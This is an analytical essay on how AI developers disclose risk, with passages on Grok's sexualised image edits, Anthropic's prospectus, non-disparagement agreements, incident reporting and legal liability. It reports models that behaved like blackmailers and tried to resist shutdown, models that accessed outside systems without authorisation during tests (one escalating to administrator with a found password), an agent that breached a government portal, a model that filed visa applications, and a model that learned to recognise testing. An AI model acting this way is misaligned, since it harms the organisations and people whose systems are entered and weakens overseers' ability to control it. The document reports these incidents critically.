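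OpenAI's second plan was harder to oppose than its first, partly because it was vaguer. Many headlines treated the announcement as a victory for the critics. But Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, warned in a thread reproduced by thezvi that "nonprofit control" could mean almost anything. If it meant only extra votes as a shareholder, the nonprofit might lose its direct say over whether to release a model. That objection is much harder to turn into a slogan than "OpenAI is abandoning its charity".

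On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers clarified in a letter to California's attorney general that the nonprofit would be able to dismiss the company's directors. The letter only became public later. Tyler Whitmer of Not for Private Gain welcomed this power but called it a "far cry" from the direct control the nonprofit had at the time. The second plan also attracted less opposition because it gave critics some of what they had asked for, so vagueness can't explain all of the difference.

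Openness clearly helped the campaign at the start, because it gave very different groups the same plan to oppose. The plan had not hurt anyone, so visible harm played no part. The legal power of the attorneys general seems to have mattered most. They could enforce the nonprofit's charitable purpose, and OpenAI could hardly have completed the restructuring without their knowledge. They also kept negotiating after press coverage faded, and by October they had obtained conditions that were not in the May announcement, including the safety committee's power to halt a release.

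Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally was also public, and people who understood the subject criticized it. But no attorney general had power over that promise, and Anthropic did not restore it. The two cases differ in other ways, and Anthropic's reasons may have persuaded more people. Still, the outcomes are what one would expect if the public's ability to see and judge a retreat achieves little unless someone can block it.

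### The Grok image scandal

xAI has been more willing than most developers to advertise loose limits. It promoted its chatbot Grok as less censored than its rivals and in 2025 gave its image generator a "spicy" mode. In the last days of December 2025, users of Musk's social network X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results in public replies, where the victims and everyone else could see them.

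The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Governments reacted within days.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 January | India's government gave X 72 hours to deal with the images, and French ministers reported them to prosecutors |
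| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announced an investigation, and X said Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothing on the network |
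| 16 January | California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing the images |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened a formal investigation |

X therefore took 12 days to go from the first official demands to a restriction on all users, while OpenAI took more than four months to make its partial retreat. Reporters found that the separate Grok app would still produce some of the images, but X's restriction was a real change to a product that millions of people used. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X told the regulator that it had added safeguards.

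Shame seems to have achieved little of this. Musk treated some of the early images as a joke, said users would be responsible for anything illegal they made, and accused the British government of looking for an excuse to censor people. X's first concession was to charge for the tool. The broader restriction came only after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its investigation. The timing doesn't prove that the officials caused it, because X may also have been worried about advertisers and the companies that run app stores.

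The officials could move quickly because they already had legal powers that didn't depend on anything xAI had promised. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue under Britain's Online Safety Act, and the European Commission has similar powers under the Digital Services Act. Britain's Parliament had also passed a law in 2025 making it an offence to create intimate images without consent, and ministers hurried to bring it into force.

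Official reactions differed between countries. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation in the UK, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks. The public's power over a developer therefore has to be considered country by country.

The scandal is a weaker test of openness than it looks. xAI had been open about wanting fewer restrictions, but it had not announced that it would let people undress strangers in images, and its usage policy prohibited pornographic images of real people. The public saw the harm directly. Apps made for creating such images had existed for years and drawn much less attention, probably because their users shared the results in private.

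xAI's record on other risks also suggests that openness was not what mattered. It published its revised safety framework months late and tied for the lowest score in the 2025 transparency index. Anyone could see both facts, yet neither is known to have brought a regulator to its door. There were no identifiable victims, and when xAI missed its deadline no law required it to meet one. The images had both, which is a better explanation of the speed than xAI's frankness.

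This also suggests that the public loses much less leverage from a company's openness when critics can rely on a law instead of the company's own promises. A company can take away most of the power of critics who rely on its promises by withdrawing those promises and speaking plainly. If it breaks a law, a regulator can still fine it, however open it is about its conduct. But the public also needs the company's cooperation least when there is such a law.

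### Being open without taking more risks

Being "openly risky" involves two choices that a company can make separately: how much risk to take and how truthfully to describe it. A developer can tell people more about what might go wrong without changing the model, its safeguards or its release date. OpenAI did this when it published GPT-6 Astra's improved scores together with its finding that the model had learned to recognise testing, an admission that did not make Astra more dangerous.

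A company can also take large risks in secret. Treating recklessness as honesty gives it undeserved credit, since a developer that cuts its safety tests may have less to disclose about its models than one that runs them. xAI's public replies showed how Grok treated photographs of strangers, but not how well the company protects its model weights.

In the invented example, the conduct has a 90% chance of continuing at the ambiguous company and an 86% chance at the open one. If the harm from continuing is the same in both cases, openness reduces the expected harm by about 4%. But if the open company's conduct is more dangerous by a factor of $0.90/0.86$, an increase of just under 5%, the whole gain disappears. A company that drops an important safeguard could easily add more risk than that.

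The argument for scares has the same weakness. Bing Chat may have alerted people while doing little harm, since its outbursts were mostly embarrassing, but the Grok images that alerted the public harmed the women and children in them. Nobody can choose how much harm a scare will do. People can also learn about a danger without first suffering from it, for instance when an outside evaluator publishes test results or an employee speaks to a reporter, which raises $S$ without requiring the company to behave any worse.

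Employees and investors who want outsiders to see what a company is doing don't have to prefer an openly reckless company to a careful one that exaggerates its safety. They could demand the same disclosures from the careful company and keep its safeguards. Open recklessness might anger more people, but that anger is useful only where somebody has the power to act on it.

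## What a developer that fears its own technology must say

Anyone who demands fuller disclosure from a developer needs some idea of how much would be enough. The amount is hardest to settle for a company whose leaders believe the technology they sell could kill everyone. Such a company can mislead people without saying anything false, and even people who share its fears disagree about how bluntly it should speak.

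### Lies, misleading truths, silence and mixed messages

Suppose the head of an AI company privately thinks there is a 10% chance that its work will end in catastrophe. A legislator asks him how dangerous the technology is.

A developer that believes its technology is dangerous is lying if it tells someone who asks that the danger is negligible. It also abuses that person's trust, because they have taken its word for something they can't check.

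Suppose a developer fears its later models, but when someone asks about safety, it answers that its latest model passed all its safety tests. The developer may be telling the truth, but the answer will naturally reassure her about the later models too, leaving her as badly informed as if it had lied. Some people think this is less bad than lying because she draws the wrong conclusion herself, but the developer chose the evidence so that she would.

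He might also avoid the subject. Silence wrongs people only if the speaker owes them the information. He owes it to the legislator because she asked and because she votes on laws meant to protect the public. He owes much less to a rival company that wants to know his plans.

A developer could tell a legislator about its test results, recruits that their work may decide whether humanity survives, and investors how fast its models are improving. All of this may be true, and there is nothing wrong with explaining one view in different words to different people. But the legislator can fairly complain if hearing what the developer told the recruits would have changed her vote.

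In all these cases, we can test a statement by asking whether the listener would object to how the speaker spoke if she learned what he believed at the time. Objecting to the belief itself doesn't count. If he had told the legislator about the 10%, she might have been horrified, but she couldn't have said he deceived her. The test is only as reliable as the evidence of what the speaker believed, so statements by current and former employees are especially useful.

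### The demand for plain speech

In *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, Peter Barnett (2023) asked developers to state their reasons for building artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thought it was a very bad idea to build AGI without knowing how to control it, but he accepted that a developer might have reasons to do so. For example, it might believe that someone less careful would otherwise build it first, or that researchers need powerful models to learn how to make stronger ones safe.

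He wanted each company to say that its work was very dangerous and could cause human extinction, and that it wished it didn't have to do the work. He also wanted it to explain which circumstances made it go ahead, and to name "specific, verifiable observations about the world" that would make it strongly consider stopping. Those observations are the most useful part for outsiders, who could use them to check whether the circumstances had changed.

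A commenter feared that such a statement would ruin a developer's business. If OpenAI put the chance of its technology killing over a billion people at 10%, while Meta dismissed such talk as fearmongering, business customers might prefer Meta. Another commenter replied that Dario Amodei had already publicly given a figure of around 25% without obvious losses to Anthropic. A third suggested that developers publish their statements simultaneously, though competition law might prevent this.

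Anthropic's share sale has since been a fairly good test of this worry. The company put existential risk in its prospectus, and the sale still set a record. Investors may have skimmed the warning or treated it as a formality, but it did not deter them.

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Gabe (2023) accused many people working on AI safety of hiding their belief that all AGI development should stop. They said these people publicly promoted milder measures, such as Responsible Scaling Policies, because those seemed achievable. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, campaigns for a halt to AGI development. As a result of this concealment, he and Gabe wrote, people often told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive, and that each person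 who does it makes it harder for others to be frank.

Commenters objected that this stretches the word "lying". One described a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but asks for $15 because it might pass. She isn't being dishonest unless she misrepresents what she would prefer. The objection is right about the word and about compromise, but much of the complaint still holds. A legislator would have good reason to object on learning that an adviser had called a policy adequate while privately thinking it hopeless.

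A Senate hearing in May 2023 shows that real cases can be hard to classify. As one commenter recounted, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then talked about jobs, and so did Altman in his answer. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world".

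The commenter called this a lie of omission. Altman was hardly hiding that he had once held the view, since the senator had just read it out, and two weeks later Altman signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. But a senator who wanted to know whether he still held it could fairly object to his answer. The commenter also complained that Amodei put the risk at 10% to 25% on a podcast but had not mentioned that level of risk in his own Senate testimony. The figure would have been more useful to senators than to a podcast audience.

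Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that speaking bluntly also works better. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner where the boldest warning other guests would give an elected official was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

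Soares advised the people drafting California's SB 1047 to be explicit about extinction. One of them thought the bill's defeat proved him wrong, because the bill was already slightly too controversial. Soares thought it failed partly because annual reporting requirements don't look like a response to the threat of extinction, so politicians saw the bill as an attempt by big companies to keep out competitors. He admits the defeat fits both explanations.

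His better evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, also endorsed it. But most elected officials declined to comment, and at the time no member of Congress who had praised it in private would do so publicly. Even a legislator who praised the book might not vote for a law on the subject.

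Soares does not ask people to claim more certainty than they have. He considers it courageous for a developer to say that nobody should be racing to build superintelligence but that it is trying anyway because it expects to do better than the next company, and cowardly to talk about terrorists and biological weapons when one's real fear is superintelligence.

Other campaigners have applied the argument to the developers' safety researchers. They want researchers who would prefer a worldwide halt to say so publicly, even if they think it won't happen. Policymakers look to people inside the companies to judge how serious the danger is, and "there are risks" is a much weaker warning than "please stop everyone, including us".

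### Reasons for holding back

Some researchers reply that they would lose influence by speaking publicly. An employee who embarrasses their company on a podcast may not get permission for the next interview, and colleagues may listen to them less. If that employee could otherwise persuade the company to run a better test or delay a model, staying silent in public might do more good. Raising the argument internally might also shift opinion more than a public statement would.

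The chance to influence a company from inside is a serious reason for an individual to work there, but outsiders cannot see the good that influence does. The reason is also harder to rely on once a researcher speaks publicly about safety, because an audience that hears only optimism about technical progress may conclude that the experts are content with the race. A researcher who isn't content could decline the interview or briefly mention the disagreement. A company that punished that remark would also weaken the case for trying to influence it from inside.

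Real disagreement also explains some of the silence. One reader asked Leahy and Gabe whether most safety staff believed that all AGI development should stop, and worried that critics would mistake "genuine disagreement" for secret dishonesty. Some employees think the chance of catastrophe in the next few decades is very low. Others think it is substantial but expect that governments would enforce a ban badly. Neither group deceives anyone by refusing to call for a ban, and a researcher who doesn't know the odds can honestly say so.

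Secrecy can also protect people. A developer shouldn't publish an unfixed flaw in the system that guards its model weights, or a model's instructions for making a pathogen. Most people would not object to withholding these details if they learned of it, because disclosure would put them in more danger, unless the developer had used security as an excuse to hide a bad test result. A developer can usually say that it found a serious flaw, when it expects to fix it, and roughly what it is leaving out, without helping anyone steal the weights.

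### Anthropic's prospectus, essays and staff

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 7 September 2026, after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but had convinced themselves that they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would be as responsible.

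Two of his colleagues backed much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people want) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

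Hubinger also said that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM, and that his concern was recursive self-improvement. In response to Coxon, Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had "always been transparent" about the technology's benefits and risks. That claim can be checked by comparing what the staff say with what Anthropic tells investors and the public.

Seven weeks after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a 335-page prospectus, of which 93 pages, or about 28%, were risk factors. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had used 38 pages out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Page counts are a crude measure, since Anthropic's 93 pages also cover matters such as losing key staff and local opposition to data centres.

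Anthropic tells investors about specific incidents as well as the possible dangers of AI in general. It says that models have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and attempts to resist being shut down, and that four of its own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one case in which a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond the tasks it gave them.

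Some of Anthropic's admissions are close to what Marks and Hubinger said. The company warns that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability "to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Claude increasingly carries out the company's research, "including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic also acknowledges concern about existential risk "within our organization".

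thezvi points out that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The emphasis is partly due to the document's form, since risk factors describe threats to an investment. Anthropic writes, for instance, that models developing too quickly for its safeguards "could adversely affect our business". That is mild wording for an outcome that some of its researchers think could kill everyone.

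In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says people must face the risks "squarely and without illusions", but he also says he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. He warns against "doomerism", by which he means treating doom as inevitable or thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, his colleagues Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public.

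| | Prospectus | Public essays | Staff in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Existential risk is possible; safeguards may fall behind the models | The dangers are serious; AI may soon improve itself | AI could kill everyone; Hubinger says over 10% in a decade, with no plan for superintelligence |
| Emphasis | Harm to the business | A danger that humanity can overcome | The danger and the missing solution |
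| Willingness to stop | Will not slow down alone, on thezvi's reading | Wants the industry to slow down together | Coxon wants different conditions; Marks says commercial pressure and fear of rivals keep companies going |

The three broadly agree that extinction is possible and that self-improvement is a main reason for concern, so an investor could not easily claim that Anthropic had concealed this. They differ on how likely extinction is and how far Anthropic is from a solution. The phrase "could pose existential risks" fits both a one-in-a-million chance and Amodei's own estimate of 10% to 25%. Someone who had read only that phrase might well object on learning that the chief executive's figure was so high. Anthropic could have answered the objection by printing his estimate, with his reasons and a note that others in the company disagree.

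The accounts also agree about stopping, but that is less reassuring. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in the same month that it raised $30 billion. In September its spokesperson asked for a "lawful, verifiable way" for companies to pace their releases together. thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. On this reading, Anthropic is telling investors that its success depends on the development that its essayists want the industry to be able to slow.

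Anthropic does fairly well against Barnett's model statement. It admits the danger, explains that it continues because of its competitors, and names an agreement among developers as a condition for slowing down. But it does not name any finding about its own models that would make it stop even if its competitors continued.

### Two statements about one threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In an amendment to the prospectus on 2 November, the company told investors that it might soon reach that threshold. It also admitted that it had not always recognised such accelerations immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

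In a system card dated 9 November, its published account of a model's abilities and testing, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it filed another amendment saying that the company had. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, that both statements can be true. The system card concerns one model, while Anthropic based its statement to investors on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

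Telling different audiences different things often looks like this. Neither statement is false, but a customer who read only the system card would think the threshold had not been reached. A sentence in each document referring to the other would prevent the misunderstanding. Anthropic did tell investors before they bought shares, and it said it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful human oversight. It was considering a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control.

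### OpenAI's warning and its next model

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by September 2026, so it had made no comparable statement to investors. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky. According to Nolan, he favoured voluntary steps to slow development as well as binding rules for every company. But two days later OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra.

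Someone can, without contradiction, want a general slowdown and keep training models until there is one. Pachocki also argued that researchers would need more powerful AI to make its successors safe, which gives OpenAI a reason to continue that doesn't depend on its rivals. But a legislator who heard only his call for caution might object after learning that a larger training run had started nine days earlier.

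Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after further incidents. Its representatives also said they had talked with Anthropic, Google and others about pausing. The pause showed that OpenAI was willing to stop, but it followed failures the company could not ignore, and OpenAI did not commit to what would trigger another pause. In 2023 a commenter had noted the same omission in an earlier OpenAI essay, which explained why the company was building AGI but not what would make it give up.

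### Are the warnings marketing?

Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) examined what the two companies gained from their warnings. It appeared in late September, when both were preparing to sell shares and midterm elections were approaching. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought they were seeking favour with investors and building a "moat" against smaller competitors. If a developer persuades people that AI is dangerous and that rival suppliers are less safe, it can attract money and computing power that might have gone elsewhere.

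Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, noticed that the companies wanted to set the terms of their own audits and choose their evaluators, and were not asking for more oversight from the centre. Stosz now works for Transluce, a non-profit research lab that has tested models for both developers. He therefore has a stake in how they choose evaluators, but he also knows the work well. He said even evaluators were unsure what Amodei and Altman meant by "embedded" evaluators.

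Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and advised Coxon before his resignation, feared that companies' talk about the danger would "dissipate and redirect" the political will to address it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the warnings and dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. They agree that companies benefit from talking about the danger, but Kokotajlo thinks it is real and the companies' response inadequate, whereas Sacks thinks the companies and their critics exaggerate it.

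The companies reply that they have acted on their fears. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI said that developing AI safely "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The industry also could not have invented the worry from nothing. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10%.

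The State of AI, a little-known website, argues that talking about existential risk used to be "unusually cheap" for Anthropic because its frankness set it apart from competitors. The site treats the same warnings as more serious in a prospectus, where the company can be held legally liable for what it tells investors.

That is half right, because Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by hiding a danger it believed in, but it takes little risk by listing a remote one. An investor who read about a danger before buying has a weaker complaint if it happens, so lawyers have reason to include almost everything. Finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The detailed admissions about hacking and blackmail are therefore better evidence of candour than the phrase "existential risks", because making them meant reporting things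 that actually happened.

To find out whether a warning is sincere, outsiders can look for behaviour that would make little sense if it were only useful:

- the leaders say the same thing in private messages, or under oath, as they do in public;
- they began saying it before it could help to sell anything;
- they repeat it to people whose reaction could hurt them, such as customers and recruits;
- they accept delays or rules that cost them more than the reputation is worth;
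- they let evaluators they didn't choose check their claims.

Anthropic does reasonably well on several of these. Its staff's unscripted statements are at least as strong as its official warnings, and Coxon told the Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. It also called for a slowdown while preparing a share sale, which might have frightened investors. It does less well on independent checks, because it chose its own evaluator, METR.

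A developer's warning can be sincere and still serve its interests. A locksmith who warns about burglars hopes to sell locks, but there may still be burglars, and he may have bought the same lock for his own door. Even if Anthropic profits from its warnings, it did not necessarily invent them. But the profit gives outsiders a reason to get an estimate of the danger from someone else as well, and to examine closely the remedy Anthropic recommends, where its interests are most likely to affect its judgement.

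### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

Outsiders learned what Coxon, Hubinger and Marks thought because all three felt able to say it. For years, many people leaving OpenAI could not criticise the company freely. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising it, or even mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and expected to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

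Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that he had signed and that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may not have read them closely, but he was responsible for them. The threat could keep former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they had no way to know that it wouldn't.

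These agreements did more damage than a company's ordinary silence. When a company says nothing, people can still ask someone else, but OpenAI had paid for the silence of many of the people best placed to answer. Because the agreements were secret, a reporter who found no former employees willing to criticise OpenAI could have taken this as a good sign, and would have objected on learning the real reason.

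OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers within days of the first report. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the promise not to criticise it unless OpenAI had made the same promise in return. Later in 2024 it published a policy for staff who want to raise concerns. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 one of its co-founders said that people who had signed them could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

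Coxon's criticism of OpenAI, his former employer, suggests that the change was real. But former employees still have ordinary confidentiality duties, which can stop them from publishing the internal test results or messages that would support an accusation, unless whistleblower laws protect the disclosure. Coxon could tell the public that neither company was acting responsibly, but most people could judge that claim only from his word and his colleagues' replies.

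## Designing disclosure rules that have consequences

An incident report gives the public stronger evidence than a former employee's account. But in 2026, developers mostly decided for themselves when to publish these reports and whom to tell, and officials had to work out afterwards which laws applied.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's technical report gives the July dates for its models' attack on Hugging Face. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal and the hacks by Google's Gemini model. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) covers the visa applications.

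| Incident | Company's discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication | Official action by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI later in July, with a full report on 26 August | Questions from the European Commission in October; US demand for documents on 14 October |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | By 30 July | Date unclear | 30 July | Questions from the European Commission in October; US demand for documents on 14 October |
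| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | About a month before it gave notice | 84 days after the access | By 23 September | No penalty known |
| Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | Date unclear | Date unclear | Nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked | No penalty known |
| Anthropic model submits 20 US visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | By 8 October | 8 October | 9 October | White House task force calls incident reporting mandatory, 9 October |

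The 84 days in the Medicare case consist of two delays. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before it told the Australian government, which means it had taken roughly 54 days to notice that its agent had entered a government system. It sent the notice to a general inbox for the public. OpenAI has apologised and admits that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of finishing its own investigation first.

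A reporting deadline would have shortened only the second delay, between discovery and disclosure. If OpenAI had had to report within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have heard on about day 57 instead of day 84. Shortening the 54 days before discovery would require a different rule, such as a duty to record and review what models do during tests.

CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that developers often revealed breakouts weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

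Companies that disclosed incidents still drew official attention. Anthropic itself told the State Department about the visa applications. The department processed none of them and said the episode had not compromised its systems. Within a day, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, announced that every developer must report and remedy incidents.

Google, by contrast, did not disclose until a newspaper contacted it. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. But the Commission sent requests for information only to OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials may have started with the incidents they thought most serious, but a cynical rival could still conclude that publishing a detailed report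 attracts regulators' attention.

The American reporting mandate is also weaker than it sounds. The task force called reporting a national security obligation, but Aydogan reports that its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Eight days later, the task force was still considering mandatory requirements, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. Its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027. Three federal agencies have published practices for handling incidents, but *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these practices as voluntary.

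Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, says of developers whose models hack other people's systems, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The main federal hacking law doesn't clearly support him. Fischer and Presta point out that prosecutors must prove someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, which is difficult if the model acted by itself. An organisation that a model attacked could sue the developer for negligence without proving intent, but it would have to show that the developer was careless and that the organisation suffered a loss.

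### What an accuser has to prove

Much of the legal action in autumn 2026 concerned what the companies had told people about safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It must show that a company made a claim or left something out, that this was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it mattered enough to affect their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A company that makes a factual claim must also have had a reasonable basis for it at the time.

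This test covers much safety-washing, including sincere overstatement. Its main limit is that it protects consumers, so the FTC could more easily use it against an advertisement than against a chief executive's reassuring speech to legislators.

On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cites an unnamed source who said each ran to more than 50 pages. The demands cover documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Investigators could use them to compare what a company knew about an incident with what it told customers in the same month. The source also said the FTC planned to make executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later.

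An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, which says the inquiry began in the summer. OpenAI said it would cooperate, according to Under30CEO's *FTC Investigation Targets OpenAI and Anthropic*. The subpoenas are not accusations, and the FTC is not known to have filed a complaint by early December.

Even if the FTC won a case, the company might not pay much at first, because the agency usually can't impose a fine for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order to stop, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order.

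State attorneys general can often seek penalties straight away. On the same day as the FTC's demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI separately in their own courts, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others.

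State consumer laws differ, but an attorney general generally has to prove that a claim was deceptive, not that a particular customer relied on it. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. That accusation depends on whether OpenAI unreasonably interfered with the public's health or safety, not on what it said about its product, so the states could win on nuisance even if they lose the argument about advertising.

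OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that teenagers on average use it for less than 15 minutes a day. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The average doesn't answer the allegations, because the states are worried about the users who came to harm, and a few very long conversations would hardly change the average. The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. That demand goes well beyond correcting an advertisement, and a court may doubt that consumer law allows it. No court is known to have ruled on any of the eight cases.

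On 12 November four non-profits, the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking to stop AI development altogether. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups allege the companies knowingly created a catastrophic risk. As evidence they quote the executives' warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disaster and Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world.

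Plaintiffs usually bring such a case under California's unfair competition law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A private group that sues under it must have lost money or property because of the practice. California's highest court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition if it spent resources responding to the practice, as long as it didn't spend them on the lawsuit. Under this law, a court can order a company to stop the practice and return money, but it can't award damages.

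The executives' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger, but poor evidence of deception, since the companies warned people openly. To get an injunction, the groups would probably need to persuade a judge that building the models is unfair or unlawful in itself. Few judges would want to decide that without a statute on the subject. The case could also discourage executives from sharing their estimates. No ruling in the case is publicly known.

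### Securities law and puffery

Investors have some of the strongest claims. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States is liable for any important false statement in its registration document. It is also liable for omitting an important fact if the law required the company to disclose it, or if the rest of the document is misleading without it. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. But they can recover damages only if the shares fall below the offer price. Anthropic's offer price was $83, and its shares opened at $111.50.

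Investors must prove more when they sue over a misleading statement made in an interview or a private pitch. They must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. No investor is known to have sued Anthropic or OpenAI over its safety claims.

A company can argue in its defence that a statement was a prediction. A US statute protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if the statements come with specific warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew they were false. This protection doesn't apply to a company's initial public offering, though courts may still dismiss a claim if the offering document clearly warned of what later went wrong. A company could use this defence for "We expect our safeguards to keep pace with our models", but not for a made-up claim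 that "Our safeguards passed every test", because that claim describes the past.

Stating a claim as an opinion only partly protects a company from liability. In a 2015 case about a pharmacy company, Omnicare, the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The belief may be sincere, but investors would assume the company had looked into the question. A developer that says "we believe this model is safe" could mislead investors in the same way if it had skipped the tests or ignored bad results.

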